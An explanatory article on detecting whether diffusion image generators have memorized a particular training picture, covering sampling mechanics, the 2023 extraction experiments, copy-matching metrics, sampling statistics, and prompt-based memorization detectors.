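# Testing whether an image generator has memorized a specific training picture

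## What it means for an image generator to have memorized one picture

An image generator is a neural network that learns from a large collection of pictures and produces new ones. Occasionally it reproduces a training picture almost unchanged, which researchers call memorization. They have studied it most closely in diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise from a random array in many small steps.

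Much of that research counts copies across a whole model, but the people affected often need to know about a single picture. *Image-Level Memorization Detection via Inversion-Based Inference Perturbation* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an image owner who wants to know whether a text-to-image model has memorized a particular photograph, but who doesn't know what caption went with it in training. Similarly, a hospital might train a generator on its patients' X-rays so that it can share synthetic images and keep the real ones private. Before releasing the model, it needs to know whether one particular patient's X-ray could come out. In both cases, the question is whether the model has memorized one given image, the target picture. What counts as memorizing it depends on how these models work.

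### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training begins by spoiling pictures. The training program takes a picture x, picks a time step t at random, draws an array ε of random Gaussian numbers the same size as the picture, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The quantity aₜ falls from 1 at step 0, where the picture is clean, to almost 0 at the last step, where almost only noise remains. When aₜ is 0.25, the picture has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of about 0.87. The denoiser, the network being trained, takes xₜ and t and returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Its loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖², averaged over training pictures, time steps and draws of noise. The mixing equation converts an estimate of the noise into an estimate of the clean picture, and vice versa. The score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, is roughly −ε̂ / √(1 − aₜ).

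Nothing in this loss rewards novelty. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a sufficiently powerful denoiser, perfectly optimized on a fixed set of pictures, would generate only those pictures. If no other pictures are possible, the best guess at what lies under the noise is an average of the training pictures, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy image. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight shifts to one picture. Real denoisers can make new pictures only because they miss this optimum. A theory of memorization therefore has to explain why good models copy so little as well as why they copy at all.

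To generate an image, the software draws an array of pure Gaussian noise, the starting noise. The denoiser estimates the noise in it, a procedure called the sampler removes part of that noise, and the two repeat until a clean image is left. The original recipe typically takes 1,000 steps. Samplers differ in whether they add randomness on the way. The DDPM sampler (for "denoising diffusion probabilistic model") mixes in a little fresh noise after every step except the last. The DDIM sampler ("denoising diffusion implicit model") in its usual form mixes in none. It computes an estimate x̂ of the clean picture and combines it with the predicted noise at the next lower noise level:

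x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂

With DDIM, the starting noise determines the output (given the prompt, if there is one), so one can ask what share of all starting noise leads to the target picture. With DDPM, the same starting noise can lead to different images, so the chance of getting the target picture also depends on the later random draws. For either sampler, the regeneration probability is the chance that one ordinary sample from the model is a near-exact copy of the target picture. One can also run the DDIM steps backwards, at least approximately, to compute noise that would generate a given picture. This procedure is called inversion.

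Many large generators, called latent diffusion models, add and remove noise in a compressed version of the image. An encoder first shrinks the picture to a smaller array of numbers, the latent code, and after denoising, a decoder turns the code back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model used in much of this research, compresses a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture from 786,432 numbers to a latent code of 16,384.

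Most users steer a generator with a prompt. A language encoder turns the prompt into an array of numbers, its embedding, and the denoiser takes that as a further input. Simpler conditional models take a class label such as "dog". On top of this comes guidance, in full classifier-free guidance. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

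ε̃ = ε̂(empty) + s · (ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty))

At s = 1 this is the prediction with the prompt. Jiang and colleagues use 7.5 in their experiments. Guidance pulls different starting noises towards what the prompt describes, and if training has tied a prompt to one picture, nearly every starting noise can lead to that picture. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) gives an example close to the hospital's case, in which a chest X-ray generator was prompted with a line from a radiology report that still had the blanks left by de-identification. The model produced nearly the same X-ray whatever the starting noise, while a line about a chest tube and a feeding tube gave varied X-rays.

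An unconditional model generates images from random noise alone, without a prompt or label. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses Gen(p; r) for generation from a prompt p and random noise r, and Gen(r) for the unconditional case. *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes unconditional models as having "no knobs" for steering towards a given picture. A hospital's image generator may well be unconditional.

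### Competing definitions

Under the strictest definition, a model has memorized a training picture if it outputs an image whose pixels match the picture's almost everywhere. In the standard example, Nasr and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a slightly grainy version of a photograph of her from the training set. When they prompted it for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognizable Obama, but they did not count this as memorization because the image matched no training picture.

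Other definitions are broader. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024) includes "reconstructive memory", in which a model reassembles foreground and background objects from training pictures into an image that matches none of them pixel for pixel. *TACO* (2026) separates global memorization, in which the model reproduces the layout and often the fine detail of the whole picture, from local memorization, in which it reproduces one region while the rest varies from sample to sample. The choice of definition can determine whether an image counts as memorized. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) discusses images of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. Under its definition, these images show generalization, not memorization, because no such scene exists in the films. Somebody who counts copied objects might disagree because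 of the helmet. Kriplani and colleagues remark that neither the pixel-level nor the reconstructive notion has a precise mathematical definition.

A threshold makes the definition somewhat more precise. A picture x counts as memorized if the model returns an output x̂ with ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ, where ℓ is a chosen distance between images and δ is a chosen cut-off. Nasr and colleagues mostly use the root-mean-square difference between pixels, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The generated Lotz photograph is 0.031 from the original, while the four training pictures nearest to the generated Obama are all more than 0.3 from it. Nasr and colleagues also add two conditions that shorter versions of the definition omit. At most k training pictures may lie within δ of x, which distinguishes copying a rare picture from copying something that appears thousands of times. The procedure that extracts x̂ must also not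 receive x as an input.

For someone testing a single picture, the natural definition is that a model has memorized the picture if it stores it closely enough that some input makes it produce a near-exact copy. Taken literally, this would count almost any picture as memorized, because it allows any input. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who mocked the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI by observing that one can find the newspaper's lead article on a toothpick, given a sufficiently exact way of looking at it. Diffusion models have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues ran DDIM inversion with an empty prompt, then generated from the recovered noise, and got images similar to the originals for both memorized and non-memorized pictures. For the non-memorized pictures, the information needed to reproduce the image was in the noise. The definition therefore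 has to exclude inputs that already contain the target picture. But a test of a given picture must use that picture somewhere, so the tester has to show that the copy came from the model's weights rather than from the input.

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization along the path that leads to the output. It calls a set of partly denoised images a memorization basin if every continuation from them ends in a memorized output, even when each remaining step is nudged by up to a fixed amount. The basin depends on the sampler, its schedule of steps and the size of the nudge, so changing the sampler can move the basin's boundary even though the model's weights stay the same. The definition relies on an existing rule for which outputs count as memorized. It identifies when copying becomes unavoidable during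 generation, but doesn't settle whether the model holds a given picture at all.

### Generated, possible to generate, stored

Saying that a model has generated a picture differs from saying that it can generate the picture or that it stores it. Cooper and Grimmelmann define three terms that help separate these claims. Regurgitation is when a model outputs a near-exact copy of training data, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation that a user causes on purpose. Memorization is a property of the trained model, and means that someone could reconstruct the data from it, by prompting or some other method.

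If a model has produced a near-exact copy of a detailed photograph, the photograph's content must be somewhere in the weights, because the inputs, a name and some random noise, do not contain it. This does not hold for a nearly blank picture, since two of those can match by accident. A model can also store pictures that no user ever sees, because a company can filter outputs or limit prompts. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans but permanently withholds one page in ten from its snippet view. Even without a filter, a model may be able to produce a picture that has not come up yet. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, stress that a picture missing from a set of samples may still be highly memorized.

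Whether a model "stores" anything in a legal sense is disputed. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that under American copyright law a copy is any object from which the work can be reproduced, as a disc is a copy of a film, so a model that has memorized a picture is a copy of it. The English High Court disagreed in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency's suit against the company behind Stable Diffusion. In the November 2025 judgment, published by The National Archives, the judge described the model as one that "does not store training data". The European Audiovisual Observatory also quotes her finding that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A general description of how a model acquires its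 weights does not settle whether, technically, it stores a particular picture. Stable Diffusion also reproduced the Lotz photograph, and a pattern detailed enough to reproduce a photograph is hard to tell apart from a stored one.

### Is it the output, the prompt or the picture?

Papers on "memorization detection" answer at least three questions, and not all of them keep the questions apart.

A tester can check whether a generated image is a copy by comparing it with the training set. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) applies a fixed criterion to each generated image and reports the share that are replicas. That share became noticeable when the training set shrank to 5,000 or 2,000 pictures. Testers can learn a good deal about the model this way, but very little about a target picture that never appeared among the outputs.

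*Does this prompt trigger a copy?* To answer this question, the tester needs a prompt but not the training picture. *Broken Memories* (2026) tests its detector on 500 prompts known to bring back duplicated training images and 500 ordinary ones. A company that wants to block copies as users request them needs this kind of test. An image owner who doesn't have the caption can't use it, and it doesn't apply to unconditional models, which take no prompt.

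The owner and the hospital want to know whether the model has memorized a given picture, and the tester may have only the picture and the model. Ma and colleagues found that several detectors, including their own, perfectly separated memorized from ordinary pictures on Stable Diffusion v1.4 when given the training captions. They argue that this is not enough, because a test that relies on the caption predicts whether that caption will reproduce the picture, and another prompt may reproduce it even if the caption does not. When their method had to find a prompt itself, it caught 84% of the memorized pictures at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with all of them when it had the captions. The 84% figure is the relevant one for an owner who has no caption.

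*JaRS* (2026) mixes the questions within one experiment. Under the heading of prompt-level detection, it scores prompts on Stable Diffusion but individual samples (344 memorized and 241 not) on another model. The results may all be sound, but they measure different abilities, so comparing them directly would be misleading.

An image generator has memorized a picture if it retained the picture closely enough to reproduce it. Membership means only that the picture was in the training set. A model can train on a picture without keeping a recoverable copy, and Ma and colleagues even found pictures outside the training set that scored as more memorized than some inside it.

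### How researchers score a detector

A detector usually gives each picture a number, called its detection score. Researchers test the detector on pictures whose memorization status they believe they already know, and they tend to report two figures. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random memorized picture scores higher than a random non-memorized one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. TPR at 1% FPR (the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate) is the share of memorized pictures the detector flags when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of non-memorized ones.

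Suppose a detector scores four memorized pictures at 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. It also scores a hundred non-memorized pictures, one at 0.95, another at 0.85, and the rest below 0.5. The memorized picture has the higher score in 100 + 99 + 98 + 98 = 395 of the 400 possible pairs of a memorized and a non-memorized picture, so the AUC is 0.99. At a 1% FPR, the detector may wrongly flag one of the hundred non-memorized pictures, so the threshold goes just above 0.85. Only two of the four memorized pictures, those at 0.97 and 0.90, score above that threshold, so the TPR is 50%.

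A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most memorized pictures when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. Jiang and colleagues tested plain DDIM inversion as a baseline detector on 152 memorized and 1,200 non-memorized training pictures. Its AUC was 0.938, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged about 12 of the 1,200 non-memorized pictures, it found only 59 of the 152 memorized ones.

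## Generating many samples and searching them for the picture

The most direct test is to run the model many times and look for the target picture among the results. The tester generates a batch of images, each from fresh random noise, measures how similar each one is to the target, and declares a match if any of them passes a chosen cut-off. *Finding DoRI* (2025) applies a small version of this test to Stable Diffusion, generating ten images for each training picture and counting the picture as memorized if at least one is close enough. The best-known experiments were far larger and looked for copies of any training picture.

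### The extraction experiments of 2023

Nasr and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion v1.4, which had trained on 160 million images. They expected it to copy mainly pictures it had seen many times, so they chose the 350,000 training pictures with the most near-duplicates. They generated 500 images using each picture's caption as the prompt, or 175 million in all.

They then looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 images were nearly identical despite their different starting noises, and treated each such group as a likely copy of a training picture. To compare two images, they cut each into 16 square tiles and took the difference between the worst-matching pair of tiles. Comparing whole images had produced spurious groups, such as images that shared only a grey background. They checked the candidates against the training set and confirmed 94 copies within a root-mean-square distance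 of 0.15 (saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG shifts it by about 0.02). Inspection by eye brought the total to 109.

The same procedure recovered 23 pictures from Imagen, a larger Google model, using only the 1,000 most duplicated captions. That rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, although part of the gap may come from testing only captions with so many duplicates. A photograph that appears only once in the training set is closer to the image owner's case. Nasr and colleagues tried the 500 most unusual pictures in Imagen's training set and recovered three, each of which appeared only once. They also tried 10,000 unusual pictures on Stable Diffusion and recovered none.

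Unconditional models take no prompt, so the researchers generated images without aiming for any particular picture. They trained 16 models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny training photographs of animals and vehicles, giving each model a random half. They then generated 65,536 images from each model, about a million in total, and compared them all with the training set. The search recovered 1,280 different training pictures, or 2.5% of the collection.

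Sampling a single model recovers far fewer training pictures than pooling samples from 16 models. Nasr and colleagues drew a million samples from each of two ready-made diffusion models and recovered 232 pictures from one and 301 from the other. Those two models had trained on the whole collection, while each of the 16 had trained on a subset, and smaller training sets lead to more copying. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) also points out that models trained on different subsets memorize different pictures, so pooling them raises the count.

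### Deciding whether two images match

All these counts depend on a rule for deciding when two images are the same, and the simplest rules fail badly. On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues first accepted any output within a plain root-mean-square distance of 0.05 of a training picture. Nearly all the "copies" were blue skies or green landscapes, because images of empty sky, for example, are close to one another whether or not the model has memorized any of them.

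They therefore asked whether an output x̂ was unusually close to one training picture x, compared with other training pictures that resemble it:

rescaled distance = ℓ(x̂, x) / (α · average of ℓ(x̂, y) over the m training pictures y nearest to x̂)

Here ℓ is the plain distance, α is 0.5 and m is 50. The result falls below 1 when x is less than half as far from the output as those 50 pictures are on average. In one of the paper's examples, an output that was not a copy was 0.06 from the nearest training picture, but many other pictures with blue skies were just as close, which gives a rescaled distance of around 2. In another, an output that was a copy was slightly farther from the nearest picture, at 0.07, but almost all the others were more than 0.2 away. If the 50 nearest averaged 0.2, the rescaled distance would be 0.7.

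The formula can still wrongly flag plain images as copies. Kriplani and colleagues generated 5,000 images with a CIFAR-10 model and looked at the ten with the smallest rescaled distances. Most were blurry and nearly a single colour, and none reproduced any detail specific to its supposed original. Two such images may differ in little but shade, so an output that happens to match one picture's shade can be much closer to it than to the rest. The formula can also miss true copies. If the training set holds dozens of near-duplicates of the target picture, a true copy is close to all of them, so the average in the denominator shrinks and the copy no longer stands out.

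*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) judges the rescaled distance more favourably. It applied the measure to 100,000 images from each of 41 generators and calls it reliable, but warns that the work is laborious and needs tuning. This is compatible with the less favourable judgement if a person looks through the closest matches and throws out the skies, but an automatic count is less safe.

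Pixel distance can also be large between a picture and a copy shifted sideways by a few pixels. Many researchers therefore use SSCD ("self-supervised copy detection"), a neural network that turns each image into a list of 512 numbers. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues designed it for content moderation, where platforms need to recognize banned images that somebody has cropped or written on (*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, 2022). For training, they made two altered versions of each picture by cropping, blurring, recolouring or adding text and emoji. The network learned to give both versions similar lists, and to give different pictures dissimilar lists. SSCD similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, so it is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

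Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD can mistake different photographs of the same landmark for copies, is imprecise on images made up entirely of text, and can miss a copy that fills only a small part of a larger image. They built it to produce a shortlist of candidates for a more careful method to check. Memorization researchers often skip that check and rely on a high similarity score alone to decide that an image is a copy.

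The cut-off for that verdict varies. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) chose SSCD after comparing several detectors and took a similarity above 0.5 as a sign of at least partial copying, while *Finding DoRI* requires 0.7. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) used the 0.5 cut-off in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, where they ran 100,000 real user prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1. About 1,200 of the images, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5 against some training picture. Some of these were false matches between images with simple textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the training data, and Somepalli and colleagues think the true rate of copying was probably higher.

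On unfamiliar kinds of image, even a cut-off of 0.7 may be far too low. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* reports that 0.5 often gave false positives on CIFAR-10 and raises the cut-off to 0.9. For one ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the top 5% of outputs scored 0.83 or more, but only 0.42% passed 0.9. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.85 because all embryo pictures look alike. Ordinary web images can also produce false matches. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large training set cleaned with SSCD, shows examples between different images made from the same template.

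This problem is worst for the hospital, because its X-rays all show the same part of the body in the same position. In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) measured how often matching goes wrong on medical images. They trained one generator on brain scans and another on chest X-rays, paired real images with synthetic ones, and used expert labels to identify the true duplicates. An existing method based on SSCD found every duplicate when the images were aligned, but only 29% of the brain-scan pairs and 11% of the X-ray pairs it flagged were duplicates. The proportion would probably be lower in a real search, because they had deliberately filled half the brain-scan test set with similar-looking pairs.

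Scardace and colleagues then trained a similarity network on the medical images themselves. On aligned pairs, 89% of the brain scans and 61% of the chest X-rays it flagged were duplicates, but it missed 8% and 18% of the real duplicates, respectively. So a hospital can do much better than SSCD by using a measure fitted to its own images, but about four in ten of the chest X-ray matches would still be false. The hospital should have a radiologist look at each flagged pair before accepting it as a match. It can also run the same comparison against X-rays it kept out of training, since any match with those must be false.

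### Why a score for the whole model does not settle the matter

Researchers usually summarize thousands of comparisons with one number for the model. Somepalli and colleagues find the most similar training picture for each generated image and report the 95th percentile of those similarities, the value that only the top 5% exceed. They chose it because an average would hide the few copies among many original images.

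The 95th percentile can also hide rare copies. Suppose a hospital generates 4,000 X-rays and four of them are exact copies of one patient's scan. The top 5% contains 200 images, so replacing the four copies with more typical images from that group wouldn't change the score. Kriplani and colleagues make the same criticism with an example in which a model copies much less than before but its 95th percentile stays the same. Reporting the highest similarity, or the share of images above a cut-off, avoids this problem, but the hospital would learn only that the model copies something, not whether it copies that patient's X-ray.

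Copying is very uneven within a model. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured each training picture's copying rate, meaning how often a generated image was far closer to that picture than to any other. The same model copied some pictures and produced new images elsewhere, and pictures with few similar neighbours in the training set had the highest rates. A patient with an unusual X-ray may therefore face a much higher risk of copying than the hospital's average. Nasr and colleagues found that different types of model can copy many of the same pictures. They trained a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, and recovered 361 pictures from it. Of these, 244 were also among the 1,280 recovered from the diffusion models, compared with about ten expected by chance.

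Some scores for whole models hardly measure memorization. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* examines two of them, AuthPct (the percentage of generated images judged "authentic") and the C_T score, which measures whether generated images lie closer to the training pictures than real unseen pictures do. When the experimenters replaced the training set with test pictures that the models had never seen and so could not have memorized, both scores changed little. They seem to respond mostly to other properties, such as image quality and lack of variety, and the paper recommends searching for copies instead.

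### What a failed search shows

Even if the matching works perfectly and the model has memorized the target picture, the search can still miss it by chance. If the regeneration probability is p, one sample misses the picture with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1, which would be an alarming rate for a private photograph, a single sample misses 90% of the time.

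Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, use this arithmetic for text. To have a chance c of at least one match, a tester needs

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

samples. The table applies these formulas to four regeneration probabilities.

| Regeneration probability | Chance that 10 samples all miss | Chance that 500 samples all miss | Samples for a 95% chance of a match |
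|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | almost zero | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.95% | about 3 million |

Three million samples for one picture is 6,000 times the number Nasr and colleagues generated for each caption. A memorized picture can realistically have a very small probability of being generated, particularly when no prompt steers the model. Sharma and Martiniani describe memorized pictures that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

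p is easier to calculate for a language model than for a diffusion model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or fragment of a word), so Hayes and colleagues calculate p in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities along a passage. In one example, p was 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average to generate the passage. The standard test, which makes one attempt and always takes the most likely next word, failed to extract it. For a diffusion model, a tester has to estimate p by counting copies or by some indirect measurement.

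If the count is zero, the tester can still put an upper limit on p. The 95% confidence limit is the largest p that would produce n misses in a row at least 5% of the time. It satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 500 samples without a match, p could still be as high as 0.6%. The embryo project checked 50 images for each model and guidance setting, so even if none had matched, the rate of copies could have been as high as about 6%.

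A small limit can still leave a practical risk. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about eight of the 16 models were trained on any given picture, so only about 524,000 of the million samples came from models that could have memorized it. If the picture never appeared in those samples, its average regeneration probability in those eight models could still be about 1 in 175,000. At that rate, a service that generated ten million images would produce more than 50 copies.

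The rule that ten images had to agree made the search of Stable Diffusion even less sensitive for some pictures. If a caption produced a copy of its picture once in every 100 attempts, 500 attempts would yield about five copies on average, and at least ten only about 3% of the time. Nasr and colleagues chose the rule to avoid false alarms, and with it they could pick out 50 memorized pictures from the 175 million generated images without any false positives.

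Any such limit also applies only to the prompt, sampler and guidance strength that the tester used, so 10,000 misses with one prompt are almost no evidence about whether another would produce the picture.

Generating more samples makes a test less likely to miss a memorized picture but more likely to produce a false match. A matching rule that wrongly accepts one image in a million will probably make no mistakes in 500 samples, but about three mistakes in three million. A tester looking for a very rare copy therefore needs a stricter rule, or a person to check the matches.

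When the matching is sound, a match is much stronger evidence than a miss. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has memorized a picture, and that if it has, each sample has a 0.001 probability of reproducing the picture. The tester generates 500 samples and uses a matching rule that has a 1% chance of giving a false match somewhere in the batch. A match raises the probability of memorization from 50% to about 98%, while a miss lowers it to about 38%.

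## Why a memorized picture may not appear: random noise and missing prompts

A model can store a picture perfectly and still have only a tiny chance of generating it. With the DDIM sampler, each starting noise z leads to a single image, G(z). If x is the target picture, ℓ the chosen distance between images and δ the cut-off for a match, the regeneration probability of an unconditional model is

p = Pr[ℓ(x, G(z)) ≤ δ]

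where z is a random Gaussian array. So p is the share of starting noise that the sampler carries to the picture.

This share can be very small even when a model has memorized every training picture. The perfectly optimized denoiser from the first section is an extreme case, because it can generate only its training pictures. If the training set has N different pictures and the sampler is accurate, each sample is equally likely to be any of them, so each picture has p = 1/N. A hospital that trained such a model on 10,000 X-rays and then generated 10,000 samples would still have a 37% chance of missing any given patient's X-ray. With 160 million training pictures, a tester would need about 480 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the target.

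Still, p is never quite zero. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues point out in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024) that even a model that had learned the true distribution perfectly would sometimes generate a copy of a patient's scan. Every training picture would eventually turn up with endless sampling, so the important measure is how often it does.

DDPM adds fresh noise along the way, so runs from the same starting noise can end differently. If q(z) is the chance that a run from starting noise z ends in a copy, then p is the average of q(z) over all starting noises. With DDIM, q(z) is always 0 or 1. With DDPM, p = 0.1 could mean that one starting noise in ten always gives the copy, or that every starting noise gives it one time in ten.

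This matters when a tester wants to know whether a particular starting noise leads to the picture. With DDIM, one run is enough to find out, but with DDPM the tester has to run the model from the same noise many times. If the tester draws fresh noise for every sample, it makes no difference, and the formulas in the previous section still apply.

### When a generation becomes committed to a copy

Somewhere between the starting noise and the finished image, a generation that is heading for a copy becomes very hard to divert. Jaziri and colleagues define this point through the memorization basins described in the first section. If Fₖ is the sampler's step from the partly denoised image xₖ to the next one, the definition allows a disturbance uₖ of limited size at each remaining step:

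xₖ₋₁ = Fₖ(xₖ) + uₖ, with ‖uₖ‖ ≤ b

Inside the basin, no permitted series of disturbances can prevent a copy. Once a generation enters the basin, it can't leave, because if disturbances could still prevent a copy later, they could also have prevented it from the point of entry. Raising b permits more disturbances, so the basin either shrinks or stays the same. If b is 0, no disturbances are permitted, and the basin at the first step is the set of starting noises that lead to a copy. If only copies of the target picture count, the regeneration probability is the share of randomly drawn starting noises that fall in this set.

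To find out when commitment happens, Jaziri and colleagues trained an unconditional model on 4,096 photographs of celebrity faces, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to grey. They counted an output as memorized if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. In each generation they marked a transition, the point where the denoiser's response to small changes in its input becomes concentrated in a single direction. They then took 5,000 generations that had ended in copies and searched for disturbances that would have prevented the copying.

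One setting limited the average disturbance at each step to 0.003 per pixel, less than one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital picture. When the disturbances began ten steps before the transition, the search found disturbances that prevented a copy in 96% of the generations. This fell to 54% when they began at the transition and 7% when they began ten steps after it. Larger disturbances still worked later in the process. Random disturbances of the same size almost never prevented a copy.

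Commitment therefore builds up over perhaps twenty of the 99 steps, and a stronger intervention can still prevent copying at a later step. In a heavily trained version of the same model, Jaziri and colleagues intervened much more strongly, reversing part of the denoiser's contribution at every step from the 60th onwards, and copying fell from 51.6% to 7.6%.

They concede that a failed search can't prove that a generation is in a basin, since a better search might find an escape. The test for an escape was also lenient. The final image only had to cross the one-third line, so some of the "escaped" images may still look a lot like the training picture. For somebody with a single target picture, the more serious limitation is that all 5,000 generations had already ended in copies, so the experiment measures how hard it is to leave a basin, not how often random noise enters one. A picture's basin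 could be just as hard to leave even if only one starting noise in a billion reaches it.

An experiment on a different model also found that the middle steps determine whether a picture is copied. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one denoiser on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and another on all 50,000. By the same one-third rule, 92.2% of the first model's samples were copies and none of the second's were. They then replaced each denoiser with the other for part of the process. Using the 50,000-picture denoiser in the first model only at medium noise levels reduced its copying to zero. The reverse swap at those levels raised the second model's copying from zero to 92.2%. Swapping the denoisers at high or low noise levels changed almost nothing.

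This was an extreme case, because the model copied nine times out of ten and hardly needed a special test. But it suggests why the starting noise matters so much in an unconditional model. If the final, low-noise steps mostly finish the picture that the middle steps have determined, a tester has little chance of bringing out a memorized picture once the middle steps have led to a different one.

### How a prompt overrides the noise

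With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise influences the image, and images made from the same noise with different prompts often share a layout and colours. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, observed that this influence seems to disappear for memorized prompts, as it did for the chest X-ray prompt in the first section.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain this by following the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture from step to step. (They work with latent codes, but "picture" will do here.) Suppose the denoiser receives a noisy version of a training picture x along with its caption. From the mixing equation in the first section, the error in the estimated picture is the error in the estimated noise, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level:

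‖x̂ − x‖ = √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ) · ‖ε − ε̂‖

At the noisiest step, T, this factor is large. If a_T is 0.005, for example, it is about 14. The denoiser can therefore recover the picture only if its estimate of the noise is extremely good. Kim and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If L is the average loss for this picture and caption at step T, the chance that the estimate lands within a distance r of the picture is at least

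1 − ((1 − a_T)/a_T) · L/r²

When a_T is close to 0, the noisy picture is almost indistinguishable from pure noise, so nearly the same guarantee holds when generation starts from pure noise. If the loss is low enough after training, the denoiser can estimate the whole picture from the caption alone at the first step.

The prediction with an empty prompt has no caption to go on. At the first step its estimate stays close to μ, the average of all training pictures. Guidance with strength s combines the two estimates into roughly

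μ + s · (x − μ)

At its usual strength of 7.5, classifier-free guidance multiplies every difference between the picture and the average by 7.5. The sampler mixes this exaggerated picture into the next noisy image, which is the input for both predictions. The empty-prompt prediction still gets no caption, but its input now contains traces of the picture, so it starts to move towards the picture too. If both predictions reach the picture by the last step, there is no difference left to exaggerate and the output is a copy.

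Under simplifying assumptions, Kim and colleagues show that the gap between the denoiser's predictions with and without the caption can grow before it shrinks. Suppose that, before looking at the noisy image, the denoiser gives the target picture a probability of one half with the caption and one in a million without it. When the noisy image favours the target by a factor of 1,000, these probabilities become 99.9% and 0.1%. When it favours the target by a factor of a billion, both are at least 99.9%. The gap would also be small if neither prediction had anything to do with the picture, so a tester can't conclude from close agreement alone that the model is making a copy.

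The theory assumes ideal denoisers, but measurements on Stable Diffusion v1.4 fit it reasonably well. Kim and colleagues took 446 training pictures with their captions from Ryan Webster's 2023 collection of memorized prompts and generated 20 images for each caption. For 135 captions, at least one image had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the caption's training picture. For these captions, the estimate at the first step was already closer to the training picture than for the rest, and the gap between the two predictions was larger through most of the process.

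### Detectors that test the prompt

The gap between the two predictions was the basis of an influential detector before anyone had worked out this account of it. Wen and colleagues score a prompt by the average size of the gap over the T steps of a generation:

d = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty)‖

The sampler already computes both predictions for guidance, so the score adds almost no computation. Wen and colleagues tested it on 500 memorized prompts from Webster's collection and 2,000 others, some of which were random strings. With only the first step of a single generation, the score detected 76% of the memorized prompts at a 1% FPR, in a fifth of a second. With the first ten steps of four generations, it detected 98.2%. For comparison, they generated 16 complete images for each prompt and measured their similarity with SSCD, which took about 40 seconds and detected 52.3%.

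Later detectors look for other signs of the same pull. Ren and colleagues (2024) examined how the denoiser distributes its attention over the words of the prompt. Jeon and colleagues (2025) added a measure of how sharply the learned density peaks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, Asthana and Belagiannis (2026) argue that the size of the gap is informative mainly at high noise, where the density curves about equally in all directions. At low noise, it curves much more in some directions than in others (anisotropy), which a single overall size can hide.

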